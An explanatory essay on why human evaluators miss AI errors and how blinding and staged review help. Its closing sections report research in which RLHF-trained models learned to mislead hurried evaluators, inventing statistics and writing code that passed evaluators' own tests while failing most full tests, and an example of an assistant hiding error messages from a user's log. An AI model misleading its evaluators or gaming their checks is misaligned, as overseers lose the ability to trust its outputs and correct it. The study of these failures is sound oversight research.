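If expectation makes people less careful, seeing a model fail should make them more careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

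Participants offered an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, its value to them would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. The comparison is rough, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. But they seem to have adjusted their expectations by less than the evidence warranted.

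The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than failures on complicated ones. The difference was about one cent and could easily have been chance. An evaluator who has seen a model make a silly mistake may therefore not become much more watchful, although the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not how closely people checked its work.

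Whether people correct an error depends on effort as well as belief. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Some may have recognised the error and let it stand.

### Answering first

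One remedy is to have evaluators write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this makes people less likely to rely too heavily on AI. An evaluator who has already worked out that 12 of 40 patients is 30% will probably notice when the AI's summary gives 20%.

Recchia's participants also gave an estimate first, and they still moved towards the model's answer, probably because most of them had little idea of the right one. In the team's first experiment, people were right only 55% of the time before they consulted the model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An evaluator whose first answer is close to a guess has no reason to doubt a model that disagrees with her. The aircraft experiment also asked people to answer first, and reminded them of their answers. Cadets, who were good at the task, seldom gave up their answers for wrong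 ones. But everyone answered first, so the experiment cannot show what difference answering first made.

Answering first should therefore work best for obvious errors, because the evaluator already knows enough to produce a useful answer. For harder questions, she could do her research before she sees the model's answer. The ten people who worked without AI in Recchia's experiment did roughly that, and were right 73% of the time. If such a person's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, she would disagree with about nine of the model's 12 wrong answers and about ten of its 36 right ones. She would then have 19 answers to recheck, about half of them wrong. In practice she would catch fewer errors, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

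The drawback is that she has to do much of the work the model was supposed to save her. She can't write an entire report before evaluating one, but she can work out the two or three most important figures first.

### Revealing information in stages

Some forensic laboratories apply the same idea more strictly, through a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene, which is often smudged, and records the features she can make out. She sees the suspect's print only afterward, because if she saw that clear print first, she might find its features in the smudge. She may change her notes later, but the original record shows what she changed. The laboratory can also withhold facts that are irrelevant to the prints, such as a confession.

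A company could evaluate AI outputs in a similar way.

1. The evaluator reads the request and the source material, and writes down what a correct output must contain.
2. She reads the output and marks anything that differs from her notes. She doesn't yet know which model produced it, how confident the model was or what other evaluators thought.
3. She sees the model's explanation and any test results, and records what she changes and why.

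The explanation comes last because it can make people rely on AI too much. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations had this effect, although they helped when they made an answer easy to check. The procedure can't hide everything, since an evaluator has to see the output to judge it, and she may guess what a model would say before she reads it. Experience with fingerprints doesn't show how well the method would work on a ten-page summary, where the evaluator has far more to write down.

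Before looking at any results, Sakana's team could easily have written down the largest speedup they would accept without an investigation. Even a 20-fold limit, well above the plausible sixfold gain, would have led them to investigate the 147-fold result.

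## Does wanting a result to succeed make graders more lenient?

Sakana's team both expected and wanted large speedups. Hope affects where people look and how they report doubtful cases, and it may also affect how long they keep checking. An engineer will probably search the scoring code for a bug if her new model scores badly, but if it scores very well, she is more likely to accept the score and start preparing to announce it.

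### Checking bad news twice

Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, and could stop once they had decided. According to Decision Science News, a research blog, people who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

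Decision Science News also describes an experiment in which people put saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and more of them repeated it.

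Some of this extra checking is sensible. A student who feels well has good reason to doubt a test that says she is ill, and people should check surprising results more carefully whether or not they like them. But by that standard, a 147-fold speedup deserves much more checking than a disappointing result.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, so the answer to the first question is usually yes. The answer to the second is usually no, because hardly any evidence is beyond criticism.

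Researchers gave 44 students a questionnaire about their emotions and told them whether they had scored high or low. Each student then had to test a claim about a study of monks and rabbis. For some students, the claim was that every low scorer in the study had died early. For the rest, it was that every high scorer had. Students saw four cards, each representing one person in the study, labeled "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", with the missing fact about that person on the back. They had to pick the two cards that would test the claim. If it was about low scorers, the right cards were "low" and "late death", because only a low scorer who died late could disprove it. Most people overlook the "late death" card. But among students whose own score the claim linked to an early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others.

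The other participants had no obvious reason to hope the claim was true, and they did about as badly as people usually do on this puzzle. So the experiment shows that disliking a claim can make people better at testing it, but it doesn't show that hoping a claim is true makes them worse. An evaluator with no stake in an output might miss nearly as many errors as one who hopes it will succeed.

Kunda (1990) distinguished the wish to be accurate, which makes people think more carefully, from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, which makes them choose the methods most likely to produce it. An evaluator can have both wishes, so she may do every check as carefully as she can while her hopes determine which results she checks.

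### Honest checks, biased results

Suppose a team runs 100 comparisons between its new model and an old one that is equally good. Bugs in the scoring affect 20 of the comparisons. Ten bugs add ten points to the new model's score and ten take ten points away, so on average they cancel out. Each check has a 50% chance of finding a bug if there is one, which means that

share of bugs that survive = 0.5^(number of checks)

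The team checks every pleasing result once and every disappointing result four times. Half of the bugs that favour the new model survive, but only about 6% of the bugs that count against it do. That leaves five bugs in the new model's favour and, on average, 0.6 against it. The two models looked equal before the team removed any bugs. The new one now appears to be 0.44 points better, even though nobody cheated and every bug the team removed was real.

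If half of the results were pleasing, the team made up to 250 checks. Checking every result twice would have taken at most 200 checks and left slightly fewer bugs. The effects of those bugs would again cancel out on average.

Unequal checking can also affect how an evaluator grades individual outputs. Many people take a second look before they reject someone's work, because wrongly reporting a fault is embarrassing. Grader A from the earlier example catches 70% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table assumes that A's second look is as good as the first and independent of it.

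| When A takes a second look | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Only before rejecting | 49% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.18 |
| Only before approving | 91% | 19% | 2.2 | −0.23 |

Looking twice makes A better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones in both cases. But if A looks again only before rejecting, the share of flawed outputs that A misses rises from 30% to 51%. c rises although A's standard stays the same, as it did when A left outputs unread. In practice the effect would be smaller, because people tend to repeat their mistakes.

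### Doctors who know who got the treatment

Medicine has by far the most data on graders who may be hoping for a particular result. In many clinical trials, an assessor judges whether each patient has improved. Assessors who know which patients received the new treatment may judge those patients more generously, which researchers call observer bias. Blinding means withholding facts that would give an evaluator a hope or an expectation, in this case who received which treatment.

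In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients. Most of the outcomes, such as how well a patient could function, required judgment.

The researchers measured the bias with a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose 100 patients receive a new treatment and another 100 receive an old one. A blinded assessor finds 20 patients still ill on the new treatment and 30 on the old. The odds of still being ill are 20 to 80 (0.25) with the new treatment and 30 to 70 (0.43) with the old. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.58. The lower this ratio, the better the new treatment looks.

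An unblinded assessor agrees with the blinded one about everyone except six patients on the new treatment, whom she considers recovered. She therefore counts 14 patients in that group as still ill, which gives an odds ratio of 0.38. Dividing this by the blinded assessor's odds ratio of 0.58 gives a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.65. A ratio of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference.

Across the 21 trials, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. They did so by misjudging a median of only 3% of patients per trial, the same share as in the example. A company's own staff could therefore agree with outside graders on 97% of outputs and still be seriously biased, if almost all the disagreements go in the same direction.

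The ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the unblinded assessors were harsher on the new treatment. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later updated the analysis with 66 trials and 9,451 patients and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 29% on average.

Comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors can't separate hope from expectation, because an assessor who knows that a patient received the new treatment may have both. The two assessors may also have had different information. If the blinded assessor works from photographs while the unblinded one examines the patient, the blinded one may make more random mistakes. Such mistakes make two treatments look more alike, so they could account for part of the apparent exaggeration in the unblinded assessor's results.

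### Comparing different trials

Researchers can use many more trials if they compare blinded trials with unblinded ones. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) that trials described as double-blind may also be larger and better run, which could explain a difference in results.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of both kinds. The ROBES study, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), used only comparisons between trials.

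| Analysis | What it compared | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Two assessments of the same outcomes, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Trials with and without blinded assessors, 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | The same, adjusted for other features of the trials, 397 trials | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| Savović and colleagues | Trials with good blinding and trials with poor or unclear blinding, 1,678 trials | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) |

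In the example with 200 patients, a ratio of 0.86 would mean that the two assessors disagreed about roughly two patients instead of six.

If generous grading causes the difference, it should be largest where the assessor has to use judgment and absent where the outcome is death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) seems to support this, with a ratio of 0.64 for subjective outcomes and 1.01 where four studies pooled subjective and objective ones. But the 0.64 shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence, because it comes from a single study and matches the 2012 result exactly, including its confidence interval.

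The ROBES study found that trials with poor or unclear blinding reported larger benefits, but contrary to expectation, the difference was not consistently greater for subjective outcomes than for deaths. Lenient grading can't change whether a patient died, so something else must explain at least part of the result. Savović and colleagues counted blinding of patients, staff and assessors together, and staff who know who received the new treatment may also give those patients better care. Trials with good blinding were also more likely to hide the next patient's treatment assignment from recruiters, which prevents a different bias.

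Other comparisons between trials found no effect. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, looked separately at blinding of patients, staff and assessors, and found no average difference for any of them. Pitre and colleagues' adjusted figure of 1.04 probably comes from the same data. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) examined reports of side effects in 858 trials. The ratio was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07), and almost the same for subjective harms, which gives no sign that assessors who hoped a drug would succeed played down its side effects.

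Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patient gives better evidence about grading, because the patient, treatment and trial quality are identical. These comparisons suggest that unblinded assessors favour new treatments, at least when the outcome requires judgment. The size of the effect is much less certain, and trials with two sets of assessors may not be typical.

### Experts who know who hired them

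An experiment with forensic experts comes closer to separating hope from expectation. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk scales. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

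Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put about 80% of the prosecution's experts above the average defence expert.

The experts all read the same files, so being hired by one side gave them no extra information about how dangerous an offender was. The bias must have come from their relationship with the client. They may have wanted that side to win, wanted to please the person who hired them, or hoped for more work. A contractor paid by an AI company to evaluate its new model has similar reasons to be lenient, even if nobody asks for a good score.

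Risk scales, like the ambiguous pictures, leave room for interpretation, and two experts can defend different scores for the same file. The experiment therefore doesn't show that experts overlooked anything obvious. The trial assessors also disagreed mostly over matters of judgment.

### People who like AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how well 2,784 people found definite errors in what they believed to be AI output. This is the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Beck and colleagues posted a preprint in 2025, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in April 2026.

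Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

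How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Many participants probably lacked the knowledge to recognise those errors, so the errors weren't obvious in the sense used here. But people still missed about a fifth of the errors that anyone could have found by comparing a figure with the table below it.

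A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. The more sceptical participants raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Sceptics' higher accuracy may depend on how common errors were. In an invented example, a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. If four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is still 70%, but the enthusiast's rises to 79%. A company whose model rarely makes mistakes therefore should not assume that sceptics will be its most accurate graders. It may still prefer them if missing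 an error is much worse than rejecting a correct figure.

Beck and colleagues measured people's attitudes toward AI rather than assigning them, so people who like AI may have missed more errors for some other reason. The link remained after they adjusted for demographics and time spent on the task, but they could not adjust for everything. Liking AI is also different from hoping that a particular output is right, because someone who likes AI may simply expect it to be accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who probably view AI more favourably than most people, might overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems, but the experiment did not test any AI researchers.

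### Bonuses and extra work

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference either.

Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before rejecting a figure, as a stake in the result might. Because participants were randomly assigned, the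 evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for the link with attitudes.

To avoid this effect, a company can ask one group of people to find the errors and another to correct them, as Beck and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, the person best placed to report an error also has a reason to ignore it.

### Has anyone given graders a stake?

No published study appears to have randomly given some evaluators a stake in an AI output's success and compared them with evaluators who had none. In the experiments by Beck and by Recchia, people earned bonuses for being right, whether the AI was right or wrong. A grader whose promotion depends on a successful launch instead benefits when the output passes.

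*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) suggests that some decision-makers may prefer AI systems that don't explain their advice, especially when their own money and morals are at stake. That would fit with people avoiding information that might cast doubt on an answer they like, but taking advice is different from grading an output.

The claim that hope makes AI graders lenient therefore rests on evidence from trial assessors, forensic experts and people judging claims about themselves. The inference is reasonable because an AI grader may also tend to stop checking once it has the answer it favors, but nobody knows how many more errors it would miss.

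### Hiding who made the output

Blinding graders addresses both hope and expectation, so a company can do it without knowing which is the bigger problem. It can replace the models' names with random codes, mix the new model's outputs with those of an older model and competing models, and keep the key from the graders until they have submitted their ratings. It needs to do this from the start. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review of the practice, warns that no statistical method can reliably remove this kind of bias afterwards.

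Blinding can also protect a model from unfairly harsh grading. *There is bias in AI*, an article from the consultancy BTS, describes experiments by Zhang and Gosline at MIT in which knowing whether a person or an AI had written a text biased people's judgments of its quality in favour of human work. A grader who dislikes AI might underrate a sound output if she knew its source, just as a developer might overrate her own model.

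Medical researchers often don't use blinding even though they know about observer bias. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, looked at 125 trials in leading journals in which some of the people involved knew who had received which treatment. Researchers reported blinding the person who judged the main outcome in only 26% of the trials. The figure was 71% when that person had no other role in the patients' care, and 24% when they were a carer or doctor.

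Graders from outside the development team are easier to blind. A developer who has tested the same model for weeks will probably recognise its answers, even if a code replaces the model's name. The company could ask another team to do the grading, but that team may know less about the task and so miss errors the developer would recognise.

### When style gives the model away

Outside graders may also learn to recognise a model by its style. One model may write long answers with many headings, while another uses short paragraphs and often apologises. A grader who has read hundreds of answers from each could guess which model wrote an answer without seeing a name.

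The company can test for this by asking graders to guess which model wrote each output. If two models are equally common, random guesses will be right about 50% of the time. If the graders are right 70% of the time, they may have recognised 40% of the outputs and guessed the rest. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers rarely run or report such tests in their trials.

Asking a grader to guess which answer came from the new model can be a misleading test of whether she recognises its style, because she may assume that the better answer is the new model's. If the new model is better, she will often guess correctly without recognising its style. Asking for her reasons helps, as does having her guess from a few sentences that give little sign of the answer's quality.

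Removing stylistic clues is harder than removing names. Asking every model to use the same format and length would help, but it would change what the company is testing, since customers will see the usual format. Having another model rewrite all the answers in one style is riskier, because the rewriting could correct errors or introduce new ones. For factual work, the company could extract the figures and references from each output and have graders check them without the surrounding prose, but the graders would then miss any error in the reasoning that connects the figures.

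Blinding also works better for comparisons than for deciding whether a single model is good enough. A developer grading unlabelled answers from an old model and a new one doesn't know which to favour, but if every answer comes from the new model, removing its name doesn't hide that she is grading the model she hopes will succeed. Mixing in answers from other models would make her less sure which answers to favour, but she would have more to grade.

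In some evaluations, people hope for a particular result, whichever system produced it. Hiding which system wrote a kernel would not stop an engineer from being pleased with a 147-fold speedup. Some particle physicists deal with this problem by adding a secret number to their results and removing it only when they have finished checking the analysis, so that they can't stop checking as soon as they see the answer they want.

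A team comparing its AI model with another could do something similar. A colleague would randomly label the models A and B, and the team would look for bugs in the scoring without knowing which model was its own. The team couldn't tell whether a surprisingly high score for A was good or bad news, so it would have no reason to check that score less than a surprisingly low one. The colleague would reveal which model was which only after the team had recorded its checks and finalized the scoring code. If the team then wanted to look for more bugs because its model had lost, it would have to do so openly and check the winner's results just as thoroughly.

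## What do paid labelers miss, and what does training make of it?

A developer may hope that her model's answer is right, but a paid labeler usually earns the same fee either way and may not know which company made the model. If the labeler still misses an obvious error, a tight time limit, fluent wording or vague instructions may explain it better than hope does. At most, the labeler may hope for an easy task, and people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer figures when they had to type the correct figure for each one they rejected.

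### What an overall score leaves out

Companies often ask labelers for a single judgment of quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well such a judgment reflects particular kinds of error. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing to answer. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

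The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and details that misrepresented the source material lowered it much less. Training on such scores would therefore penalize a model more for declining to answer than for making something up.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. The researchers included answers that belonged to a different request, and raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But the raters may have overlooked the false statements, or noticed them and thought them minor. The workers who marked errors may have made mistakes, which would make the link between errors and overall scores look weaker than it is. They agreed less about false statements (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

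Workers also marked more statements as false in the misplaced answers, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true and the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a poor impression of the whole answer and then marked it down on everything. A good first impression could likewise lead a labeler to pass a false statement, even if the form asks about false statements directly.

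### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the workers. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The workers reported fewer false statements than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones.

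Workers reported more false statements in the cautious texts than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Hesitant wording therefore probably led workers to flag some true statements as false, as well as to catch some errors they would otherwise have missed. Both effects would occur if workers became more willing to call statements false, even if they were no better at telling true statements from false ones. The comparison wasn't blind, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could notice the tone of each text as they checked it.

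Assertive texts also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, because the models differed in other ways too.

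### What labelers believe about the model

Labelers can have expectations even when they have no stake in the result. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of videos from a driving simulator and asked which driving they preferred, in order to improve a self-driving car. Both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

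People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would favor caution more about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed reliably from people who had watched nothing. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they felt extremely confident about.

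It makes sense for a labeler to consider a driver's ability, because a short road along a cliff is a good choice for a skilled driver but not for a clumsy one. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, a program that never slipped learned to score 7.9 points on average when its simulated labeler knew that, but only 3.5 when the labeler assumed it would often move at random. The researchers suggest telling labelers about a system's known limitations.

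That advice conflicts with blinding, and it suits driving better than fact-checking. Twelve of 40 patients is 30%, not 20%, no matter how good the model is at arithmetic, and a labeler who hears that the model is excellent may not do the division.

### Do labelers have stable opinions?

RLHF also assumes that labelers have settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared ratings that the same person had given to the same or very similar content on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of 683 pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests were, 17% of the paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

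A greeting contains no error to miss, but in another case a model had simply repeated the user's message. The same person rated this reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 1 shows that they could recognise the fault, so the 47 was probably a miss. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this person didn't read the reply carefully, but they doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. However, someone can pass an occasional check and still skim most of the answers.

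Excluding the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half had rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results as well as adding noise. Both findings could have other causes. Excluding people at random would also flip some close verdicts, and anyone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent, which could explain why the more consistent half gave higher ratings.

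*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether labelers notice when somebody changes their answer. Fifty online workers chose the better of two AI responses and then explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers did not object to 91% of these swaps. One worker chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, was then shown an answer stating that Lucifer *is* a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

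Workers missed the swap partly because the page no longer showed both responses side by side, so they had to rely on memory. Some also noticed more than they reported, since nine who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have doubted their memory or not wanted to make a fuss, and a labeler who spots an error in an output might stay silent for the same reasons.

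### How misses steer training

How labelers' missed errors affect a model depends on whether the misses follow a pattern. Suppose a model can answer in a plain or a polished style and is right half the time in each. Labelers approve right answers 90% of the time in both styles, but the polished style makes wrong answers more convincing.

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
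| Right answers that labelers approve | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that labelers approve | 30% | 60% |
| Expected approval | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The expected approval is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 for the plain style and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75 for the polished style. Training rewards approval, so it moves the model towards the polished style.

If the model used both styles equally at first, labelers approved 67.5% of its answers and missed 45% of the wrong ones. Once it uses only the polished style, they approve 75% and miss 60%. The model is still right only half the time, but the company sees approval rise by 7.5 points and may think the model has improved. Plain answers would have to be right 75% of the time to get as much approval as polished answers that are right 50% of the time.

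The usual penalty for straying from the original model limits the change. If the reward model gives each style its average approval as a score, and the penalty has weight β, then the ideal result of training is

share of polished answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/β))

where 0.15 is the difference in approval. With a β of 0.15 the share rises from 50% to 73%, and with a β of 0.05 it rises to 95%. A stronger penalty would also slow down real improvements.

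Misses unrelated to style don't push the model toward either style. If labelers approved 45% of wrong answers in both styles, each style would have an expected approval of 0.675. Random mistakes still weaken the training signal. Wu trained reward models on human preferences after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses in a small model, and halving it in a larger model took about 33%. Agreement with labelers, the usual measure of a reward model, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were wrong.

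Swapping half of the labels left them with no information about which response people preferred. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses then worked no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept rising as the number of responses grew. The scores had also become more closely tied to length. A company can't rely on rising scores or approval to show that its model is improving. It could instead have experts check a sample of answers without a time limit, before and after training, and compare the change in accuracy with the change in approval.

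### Three minutes to check a story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models in three ways and had people judge answers from before and after training.

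The first reading setup used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The second used a general one trained on choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they first watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

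Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. In the reading task, a correct verdict paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Nobody told either group whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

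| Setup | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Misses, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Misses rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setup, 23.5 in the second and 18.3 in the third. With the specific reward model, readers did worse than chance.

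Hope is an unlikely explanation, since evaluators didn't know which model they were judging and earned more for being right. They didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The time limit probably explains why misses were so common even before training. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take around 15 minutes to read. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself. The answers must have become harder to judge in that time.

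In the second reading setup, the model was right about half the time both before and after training. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that people wrongly rejected about 35% of right answers before training and 26% after it. Their sensitivity fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1, and their criterion rose from roughly 0.15 to 0.6. They seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more willing to approve answers. These are rough estimates, because the miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

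Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. One started by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Its programs also became harder to follow, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

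Some of these errors were not obvious. A reader could recognise an invented statistic by searching the text for it, but an expert can take a long time to find the fault in a program that fails only on unusual inputs. The result for programs also came from only ten programmers and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025).

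In the reading task, the software cut each text short before giving it to the model during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models weren't given the text, so they could reward a correct answer only by luck. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original code, the model learned to choose "A" nearly every time, or "B" nearly every time, and argue for it.

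They then repeated the second reading setup with the full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the texts again. The model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but may not be the only reason for the original result.

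The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, the setup with the specific reward model, or the human evaluations. They report that the original team defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything.

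The criticism is mostly about why the model became misleading. Whatever the cause, people missed more of its wrong answers after training, so the study is still good evidence that hurried evaluators are easier to fool with better arguments. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF usually produces such arguments, at least where the model could get more reward by being right. A model that is right 72% of the time gives people fewer wrong answers to miss, but nobody has measured whether its remaining wrong answers are more convincing.

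*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before. On one of the tests, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements all became more common.

### Errors the labeler cannot see

The reward models in the reading task judged answers without the text, and labelers often lack relevant information too. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what a model did. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log the user reads.

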